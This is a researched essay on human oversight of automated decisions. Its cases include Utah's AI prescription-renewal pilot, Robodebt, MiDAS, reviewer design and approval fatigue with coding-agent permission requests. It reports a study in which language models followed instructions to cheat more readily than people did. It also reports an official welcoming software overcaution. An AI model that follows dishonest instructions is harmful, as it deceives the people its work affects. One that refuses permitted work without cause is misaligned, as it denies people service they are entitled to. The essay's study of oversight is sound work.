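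This way of counting can only raise the figure, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had not approved. If she had also checked the other 655 and objected to 9 percent of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83 percent of the recommended renewals. The rule also makes real mistakes more likely to pass. If each doctor wrongly approves one unsuitable renewal in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, an unsuitable renewal has a 19 percent chance of getting at least one approval.

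The second review does show that doctors disagree with each other, so the 9 percent is not simply the software's error rate. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, reviewing a decision the software had already made from information it had collected. In the Nigerian clinics, doctors who read only the written records had a higher opinion of the model's help than doctors who had examined the patients.

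Doctronic had also told Fortune that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time. That figure comes from the treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, so it doesn't show how well the system handles renewals.

How the state counts agreement could determine whether a system moves to the next stage. Doctronic's contract lists the measures but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs in a similar pilot, to reach more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne treatment, needs 95 percent agreement and no serious adverse events, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Doctronic's agreement rate would miss both companies' thresholds if counted as 91 percent, but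 would meet Nolla's if counted as 97 percent. A state should therefore set the counting method and the pass mark before it sees any results.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now passes to doctors needlessly. These number 87 per 1,000, and each delays a patient. But a looser threshold would probably also approve some of the 193 requests that doctors thought needed their attention. The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

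### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

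The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the board's role was advisory and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The doctor's review was a fair reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later stages, when no doctor would review most renewals beforehand. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review would become occasional under this design.

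The board probably overstates how carefully doctors renew prescriptions now. In its May memo, the Office noted that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a doctor's authorisation. But it conceded that missing information matters most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers. For example, a pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected but doesn't show whether her kidneys are failing.

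The Office considered requiring access to each patient's medical record but decided against it, partly because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. This keeps the service open to people without a doctor, though the software also has the least information about them.

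Critics have already changed the pilot. In March, the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello noted in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that nobody planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one and set up a working group with the board. After about three months, the Office had no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits, according to its page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In July, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctors were still reviewing every renewal about seven months after the launch.

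Utah has meanwhile gone further with other companies, adding pilots in October for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic-floor care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya writes that the pilots could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). This time the state announced outside evaluators at the launch, according to Stevens (*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

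### What a clean audit proves

Suppose doctors had reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the chance of 250 clean reviews is (1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a 1.2 percent error rate, 20,000 renewals would include about 240 errors.

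| Reviews with no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 20,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 48 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

The second row applies if both of the contract's full-review stages produce a clean record and each patient renews one drug. For one drug class with 28 clean reviews, the error rate could be as high as 10 percent. The same arithmetic applies to Nolla's target of no serious adverse events. Even if 100 patients have none, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

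These limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70 percent, the upper limit on the true error rate after 250 clean reviews is 1.7 percent, or about 340 errors in 20,000 renewals.

Once the company moves to sampling, it will soon find a common error but may miss a rare one. If the software makes 20 errors in a month, a 10 percent sample has an 88 percent chance of including at least one. If it makes three, the chance is 27 percent, or 14 percent with a 5 percent sample. Most errors outside the sample go uncorrected, and reviewers find even those inside it only after the patient has the tablets. Sampling therefore helps the company decide whether to keep the software running. Where a single mistake could kill someone, the software needs a rule that stops it beforehand, such as Legion's requirement to hand off any patient who shows signs of being suicidal.

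The count should also restart after any major change to the software, because the earlier reviews covered a different system. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption and faces less scrutiny than it did at the start.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Autonomous software has a longer record in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of a patient's eyes taken at an ordinary doctor's office. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the images.

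Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent, above the pass marks of 85 and 82.5 percent that the researchers had set in advance. They compared the software with a specialist reading centre that had more detailed images, which is a much stronger test than asking the company's doctors whether they agree with the output.

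The software misses about 13 of every 100 patients who have the disease. But the disease usually develops slowly, so the next yearly screening may catch it, and a false alarm leads to an appointment with a specialist. A specialist may be more accurate than the software, but patients who are referred to one often don't go, and so aren't screened at all. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate examination by the software or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, compared with 22 percent of the second group within six months.

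### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia and Michigan used automation to accuse people. From 2016, under a scheme later known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency compared the income claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the claimant didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman claimed a benefit while out of work for half the year, then earned A$26,000 in the other half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully reported no income. The system would calculate that she had been overpaid. To clear herself, she would have to find payslips that might be several years old. Officials had previously done much of this checking by asking employers for the records.

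The government conceded in a 2019 court case that it could not establish a debt by averaging alone. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

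Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS. It could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, then treat any week that didn't match as a sign of fraud. The system sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and gave them ten days to reply. If they didn't, it determined that they had committed fraud. They then had to repay the benefit, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the benefit amount, and the state could take the money from their wages or tax refunds.

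*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018, IEEE Spectrum) gives the results of the state's later review of cases from October 2013 to August 2015. Software alone made the accusations in 40,195 cases, and 85 percent of them were wrong. An employee had some involvement in another 22,589 cases, and 44 percent of those accusations were wrong. In total, about 44,000 accusations were false. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to a further settlement of $20 million.

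The cases with human involvement may have differed from the others, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't measure what the employees contributed. But a 44 percent error rate is still disastrous, so adding a person to the process did not fix a system that treated a failure to respond as evidence of guilt.

In Utah's pilot, the software doesn't renew a prescription if it can't confirm something, and the patient can turn to a doctor. In Australia and Michigan, by contrast, missing information counted against claimants, who had to prove their innocence even though the agency hadn't proved its case. A simple audit could have revealed the problem in either place. Michigan could have found it by phoning a few employers before it took anyone's wages. With 85 percent of the accusations wrong, the chance that three chosen at random would all be sound was about 1 in 300.

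### Appeals

When software makes the final decision, an appeal may be the only way for the person affected to bring a human into the case. There are good figures on appeals in American health insurance, although both people and software make the denials. KFF, a health research organisation, reports that private Medicare insurers denied about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those appealed. In plans sold on the federal marketplace, patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims, and insurers reversed 44 percent of the denials that were appealed.

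People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so these success rates don't show that 82 percent of all denials were wrong. But unappealed denials matter more because there are far more of them. In the Medicare figures, insurers reversed roughly 306,000 denials, while about 2.8 million went unchallenged. If only a fifth of those would have been reversed, patients missed out on about 565,000 approvals, nearly twice as many as they won on appeal.

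An agency can't use a low number of appeals as evidence that its system works, because many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, most insured adults didn't know they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Other people are too ill to deal with the paperwork, or give up because the claim is small. In Michigan, some people first heard of the accusation against them after the deadline for challenging it had passed. People also have no reason to appeal errors in their favour.

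Even a successful appeal may help only the person who brought it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative tribunal, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not establish a debt. The government didn't challenge his rulings in a higher court, the tribunal didn't publish decisions at his level, and Robodebt continued for more than two years. An agency should treat each successful appeal as an audit finding and search for other cases with the same fault. It should also suspend collection while an appeal is pending, and review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

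People affected by such decisions seem to want a human to take part. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a city's search for illegal holiday lets. They interviewed 21 people who rented out property and then showed 223 participants different versions of the process. Participants thought a person working with an algorithm was more able and more benevolent than an algorithm alone. Those who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity highly also tended to think the process was fair. Neither the type of model (fixed rules or probabilities) nor whether its data were public had a clear effect on its own.

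Earlier research was less conclusive. Yurrita and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant difference in perceived fairness when a person supervised the algorithm, checking either every decision or only the uncertain ones. Other research suggests that people prefer human decision-makers because they expect to be able to persuade them, and because a person can consider things that are hard to measure. If so, an appeal should let claimants explain their circumstances to someone who can act on them, rather than just have a second official check the same data. But these findings concern how fair a process seems, and a claimant may be satisfied with a reviewer who corrects very few errors.

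### Who answers for the mistakes

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for a harm. We hold people responsible for what they can control, and control requires knowing roughly what will happen and being able to change it. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

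Deborah Johnson (2015) replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, and that the technology doesn't force them to leave one. The audit arithmetic supports her, because Doctronic can estimate how many patients will get a wrong renewal, even though it can't predict which ones, and it decides whether to operate at that error rate. An employer likewise answers for a driver's accidents without foreseeing each one. The maker of IDx-DR has accepted liability for the system's errors and carries malpractice insurance.

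However, liability doesn't close every responsibility gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from the duties to explain a decision, account for it in public and prevent harm. An insurer can compensate a patient, but it can't tell her why the software renewed the drug. Some failures also involve predictable technology. Robodebt used averaging, which is simple arithmetic, and a royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the proposal was probably unlawful.

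Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protect the system and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

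Utah's contract partly guards against this. A doctor's name appears on renewals that the software issues, but the state agreed not to discipline doctors who only lend their names. Pharmacists are more exposed. The contract calls them an additional layer of oversight, and they are the last people who could stop a bad renewal, but they don't see the patient's conversation with the software unless someone shows it to them.

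If the named doctor isn't answerable, the company has to be. The contract preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memo, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state's slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said that the courts haven't settled who is responsible, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

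Delegating to a machine can also make people more willing to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie, more than 84 percent cheated to some degree.

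In further experiments, participants wrote instructions for people or for language models. The models were far more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat fully. Explicit prohibitions for the task reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The models tested are well behind current ones, and rolling dice for small sums is very different from running a benefits agency. But the result about goals doesn't depend on how good the model is. An official who would refuse to sign a false accusation may be comfortable asking a system to recover more money. An agency can make that harder by having a named official approve the specific rule for accusing someone, along with an estimate of how many innocent people will be accused.

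## Giving human reviewers real power to disagree

When a machine's mistakes could hurt people, organisations usually promise that a person will review its output. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments should stop relying on that promise. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

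### Green's objection

Green argues that people can't do what these policies require of them. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion helps only if people use it well, and he cites evidence that they mostly don't. London police using live facial recognition overestimated how often its matches were right by a factor of about three. Policies that require meaningful input usually call for reviewers to understand the algorithm and weigh everything relevant. But explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and risk scores lead people to give risk more weight without noticing.

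Green also relies on Bainbridge's point about operators who must check a computer that outperforms them. He adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

Green's second criticism is that the promise of human review excuses bad systems. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion. Green argues that even perfect reviewers would make it harder to object to a system that is unjust when it works as intended.

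He proposes putting the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits. An algorithm that had passed rigorous, public tests could make decisions largely alone if they need little discretion. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people would decide without it. In the mixed cases people would also decide alone, unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. The agency would have to test its planned form of human review in experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff. Finally, it would publish its report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council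 has discussed their reports in public and voted.

The best part of this approach is its demand for evidence, which an agency can adopt without waiting for a law. Experiments on the public are a weaker guide, since the Dutch study of stereotypes found different results for citizens and civil servants. The public can also reject a useful tool, as when Flint dropped its pipe-finding tool.

### What a reviewer needs

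Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms also goes further than the evidence. Hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, for instance. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the research mixed and ask what a reviewer needs in order to reduce risk. They name four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
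- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what would happen if she stepped in.
- **Self-control.** She can choose a course of action and carry it out, which someone too bored or exhausted to pay attention can't.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone it affects.

The first three are also common conditions for moral responsibility. So if an organisation denies its reviewer the time or knowledge to catch an error, it can't fairly blame her for missing it or claim that she was protecting anyone.

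This account is partly true by definition, because someone who knows the machine is wrong, can stop it and wants to stop it will usually do so. Green could accept all four conditions and reply that people can't meet the second, because they can't tell when a machine that is more accurate than they are is wrong. The dispute is therefore over how often an organisation can meet the conditions, and at what cost. The answer will vary from one office to the next, and an organisation can find it out for its own reviewers.

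Many organisations assume that they already meet these conditions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve such false assumptions. The report is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The table matches four of the assumptions to the conditions.

| Condition | False assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
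| Causal power | Reviewers have the authority to decide | England's exam regulator set up an outside advisory group on its 2020 grading algorithm but gave it no power to change how the algorithm applied |
| Epistemic access | Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a score for the risk of partner violence |
| Self-control | Reviewers are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
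| Fitting intentions | Reviewers want what their role requires | Robodebt's managers set targets for the number of debt notices, and many staff issued them without proper review |

Other assumptions on the list concern the machine, for example that it will hand over any case it can't handle. A reviewer can do little about a case that never reaches her, so a good reviewer doesn't make up for a system that fails to detect the cases it can't handle.

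### Poland's jobseeker profiles

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. It used 24 facts about each person, some from registration and the rest from an interview in which staff had to fit open answers into fixed options. Between 2 and 5 percent of people went into the first group, who needed little help. About two thirds went into the second, which got most of the help available. The remaining 30 percent or so, many of them ill, disabled or addicted, went into the third and got almost nothing.

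Staff could change the system's result before confirming it, but they did so in just under 1 percent of cases, according to early figures. Most lacked the time to consider the decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. According to EDPS, they also had little training and no clear guidance on when to override the system, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Jobseekers had no right to learn how the system worked or to challenge its result, so this weak review was their main protection.

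Staff overrode the algorithm less than 1 percent of the time, even though many of them didn't believe in its results. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called the profiling useless in daily work and 80 percent wanted to change it. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third group.

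*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research has concentrated on the mental habits that make people defer to machines and neglected the conditions they work in. It groups those conditions into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish case supports this view. The ministry wanted staff to have the final say but also wanted uniform decisions, and local offices handled this conflict differently. In many, the computer in effect decided. In others, staff treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, or adjusted it to suit what the jobseeker hoped for. If they adjusted it by choosing different answers in the interview, a log of overrides would have missed the change. The reviewers did not stop the system. Parliament amended the law to abolish it after a 2018 court ruling on a formal point about who had the authority to decide what data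 the system used.

### Making people think before they accept

One way to help a reviewer who has time is to have her record her own judgment before she sees the machine's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, and it also leaves a record of any case where she was right at first and then changed to the machine's wrong answer.

Having reviewers judge a case first only partly protects them from deferring to the model. The dermatology doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first but still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues collected, people had mostly judged the case first. They were good at rejecting wrong advice but also rejected most of the right advice. Judging first probably suits an organisation that fears overreliance better than one whose staff already ignore a good tool.

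Forced reflection is the broader idea of making people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right three times out of four gave them suggestions with explanations. Some participants simply saw the suggestion, while others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

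| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion with explanation | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion with forced reflection | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forced reflection cut overreliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. For the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, the drop in overreliance was not significant. The three kinds of forced reflection did not differ significantly, so deciding first was no better than waiting.

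People did about equally well overall with and without forced reflection, so if they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done a little worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that, when the AI was right, they chose the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for people who only saw the suggestion. That small loss of accuracy is worth accepting where wrong advice is dangerous. However, the evidence comes from people doing a 15-minute task for $2.50, and the benefit was clearer among those who said they enjoy hard thinking. Participants also tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they made more mistakes, so an organisation shouldn't choose an interface by asking staff which they like.

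### Explanations and confidence

Explaining a machine's recommendations to reviewers is a safeguard with a poor record, though it is popular. EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictitious patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Green cites another experiment in which explanations raised people's trust in an algorithm even though the explanations had nothing to do with how it worked.

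However, EDPS also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was simple. An explanation may help if it makes the answer easier to check. A benefits officer who reads "Refused because the March payslip shows £2,140" can open the payslip and see whether the software misread it. She would have nothing to check if the explanation were only "Refused because income exceeds the limit".

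A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying one had no significant benefit on average. Sterz and colleagues describe an alternative called conformal prediction, in which the machine gives a set of possible answers. Suppose software assigns each claim to one of ten categories. The machine decides clear claims, where the set contains only one category, and a person chooses when a claim is doubtful and the set contains, say, three. The designers can set the method so that the right category is in the set at least 95 percent of the time, provided new claims resemble the ones they tested it on. For some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. But when the right category is missing, a reviewer who has to choose from the set has no power to disagree, so she needs an option to reject the whole set.

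### Training and planted errors

Training works best if it includes the machine's failures. EDPS recommends showing reviewers real examples of wrong output, because research has found that seeing failures in training can reduce automation bias. Training doesn't eliminate the bias, as Green points out, and the doctors in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors despite their course on AI. The lessons also go out of date. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks organisations to reconsider their review procedures whenever they update the system, because a new version may fail in new ways.

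A trained reviewer can still lose concentration if errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7 percent of them when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Airport security deals with this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments and telling the screener at once whether she caught them.

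An agency can do the same with files. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 files a day and the machine is wrong in one of every 200. She sees a real error about every three days, which is too seldom to keep her alert or to show how well she is doing. If her manager adds two planted errors a day, she will see 40 in a month of 20 working days. If she catches 28 of them, her detection rate is 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

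The planted errors should resemble mistakes the system has made, because reviewers will catch absurd ones without reading properly. Someone also has to withdraw any that reviewers miss before they affect a real person, and the EDPS advises against planting errors where this isn't possible. Staff should know that the programme exists and that managers will use its results to adjust workloads and training. If managers use the results to punish people, reviewers will start hunting for the planted cases.

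### From minutes per file to files examined

None of these measures helps a reviewer who has no time. Suppose she has 360 minutes a day for 180 files. A proper examination, in which she opens the original documents and reaches her own view, takes 12 minutes, while a glance at the summary takes half a minute. If *T* is her time, *N* the number of files, *f* the time for a full examination and *g* the time for a glance, the number of files she can examine properly is

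*n* = (*T* − *gN*) / (*f* − *g*)

This gives (360 − 90) / 11.5, or about 23 files. Her name is on all 180 decisions, but she has properly examined only 13 percent of them. If the machine got nine wrong and she chose files at random, she probably examined only about one of the nine.

Adding a second reviewer would more than double the number of files examined, because each reviewer would spend less of the day glancing at files. Each would have 90 files and could examine about 27, for a total of 55. Examining every file would take six reviewers with 30 files each. If the caseload rose to 720 files for one person, that person would spend the whole day glancing.

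If an agency can't afford six reviewers for 180 files, it would be more honest to have one reviewer examine the 30 that most need it than to have her approve them all. The agency should record that the machine alone decided the other 150, and those decisions then need the audits and appeals that suit a final decision-maker. The EDPS checklist supports part of this approach by including a maximum caseload per shift, no other duties during review, and breaks from demanding decisions. It gives no figure for the maximum, and no single figure would be sensible because a proper examination might take one minute or a whole day. The agency should time some careful reviews before it sets the quota.

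### Blame and independence

Reviewers also have to be able to disagree without suffering for it. In Poland, a clerk who accepted a bad profile could blame the computer, but one who changed it had to defend herself. Many offices create the same imbalance by requiring a written reason for each override and none for agreement. Sterz and colleagues warn that staff who can't easily explain an override may then let a wrong result stand. An office should still ask for reasons, because they reveal information that reviewers have and the machine lacks. It could keep the form short and also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed.

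The EDPS wants organisations to investigate the underlying causes of a failure instead of looking for a scapegoat, which is also the remedy for what Elish called the moral crumple zone. It wants reviewers to be able to pause the entire system, without reprisal, when they suspect a general fault. This power matters because a reviewer who sees the same mistake in ten files has probably found a fault that affects hundreds of files she won't review.

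A reviewer without a real choice may also feel less involved in the result. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those with one. They were right, and an organisation can hardly expect reviewers in that position to be vigilant.

Protection from blame won't help if reviewers have their own reasons to follow the system. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also check that the software treats applicants fairly. If she can correct unfairness only by inviting people the software rates lower, her two jobs conflict. According to EDPS, participants in the experiment with Italian and German professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody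 had stated those interests.

The person who checks for unfairness should therefore report to someone other than the manager whose targets depend on the output. EDPS describes further measures proposed by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who assumes that reviewers can be biased or self-interested. These measures include fixed terms or rotation, decisions by more than one person, and the option to challenge the review in court. But independence doesn't help reviewers who have no power. The outside advisers on England's exam grades were independent of the regulator but had no way to change its algorithm.

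The design of the job also affects how reviewers use their power. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that reviewers are more likely to want to do the work well if they find it satisfying. Sterz and colleagues mention that reviewers in a badly designed job may override the machine just to feel needed.

### How to read override records

To find out whether these measures worked, an organisation usually looks first at the override rate. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that a system with almost no overrides may be excellent or may have reviewers who rely on it too much. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed it in 95 percent of cases, but we can't tell from that figure alone which explanation is right.

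Checking the overrides isn't enough either. In this example, two offices each process 1,000 recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 20 | 120 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 16 | 16 |
| Overrides that created an error | 4 | 4 |
| Errors that reviewers accepted | 4 | 104 |

Both offices overrode 2 percent of recommendations, and 80 percent of those overrides were right. A manager who examined only the overrides would think the reviewers equally good. But reviewers in Office A caught 16 of 20 errors, while those in Office B caught 16 of 120. The missed errors are among the 980 recommendations that each office accepted. A random sample of 200 of these would contain about one error in Office A and 21 in Office B.

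Someone then has to establish which decisions were right. Later events sometimes show this, as when an investigation finds that a claimant hid income. Often there is no such evidence. A rejected borrower, for example, never gets the chance to repay. In those cases, a second reviewer can decide the case again without knowing what the machine or the first reviewer concluded. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling perhaps 10 percent of the logs, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It would also help to log how long each review took and whether the reviewer opened the file.

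A high override rate may likewise mean that the machine performs poorly, the cases are unusually hard, or staff don't understand the screen. EDPS and Green agree that if a system needs frequent correction, the organisation should repair it or stop using it.

Some official guidance treats a very low override rate as a sign that the decision is really automated. A low rate is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but an override quota would be harmful. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and reviewers must override 100 of them. Even if they correct every error, they also have to reverse 50 correct decisions, so the total number of errors stays at 50.

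### Permission requests from AI agents

Many ordinary users have become reviewers of software agents that write code or operate a computer. Such an agent may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests.

Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a careful user would also have approved most of them. But a person who approves about thirteen requests for each one she refuses soon expects to approve the next one, and she may stop reading them. Anthropic gave this fatigue as a reason for letting another model screen the agent's actions.

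As users gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. This approach can be sensible when the user can undo a mistake, but it's a poor one when a single command could delete a company's records.

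A better approach is to ask reviewers for approval less often. Anthropic found in internal use that confining its agent to a part of the computer where it could do little damage reduced permission requests by 84 percent. The remaining requests would be more likely to need a person's decision. Benefit offices can do the same by limiting what the software can do without approval and requiring approval only for steps that are hard to reverse.

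### Losing the ability to check

Even a reviewer with time and authority needs to know how to do the job without the machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that exposure to a machine may weaken this ability. Four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

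The doctors may have become used to waiting for the software's signal and searched less actively without it. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so other changes could explain the result. The centres did 795 of the examinations before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with its help, so doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, which is below the original rate. If lost skill were the whole explanation, one would expect the software to make up for more of the loss. The study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't establish whether they lost skill, or how much.

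*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a later experiment that used random assignment but examined how people acquire a skill. In it, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without the assistant, those who had learned with it scored 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Within the assisted group, those who asked the assistant about concepts did better than those who let it write the code. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. An ordinary chatbot improved their practice work but lowered their later exam results by 17 percent, while a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

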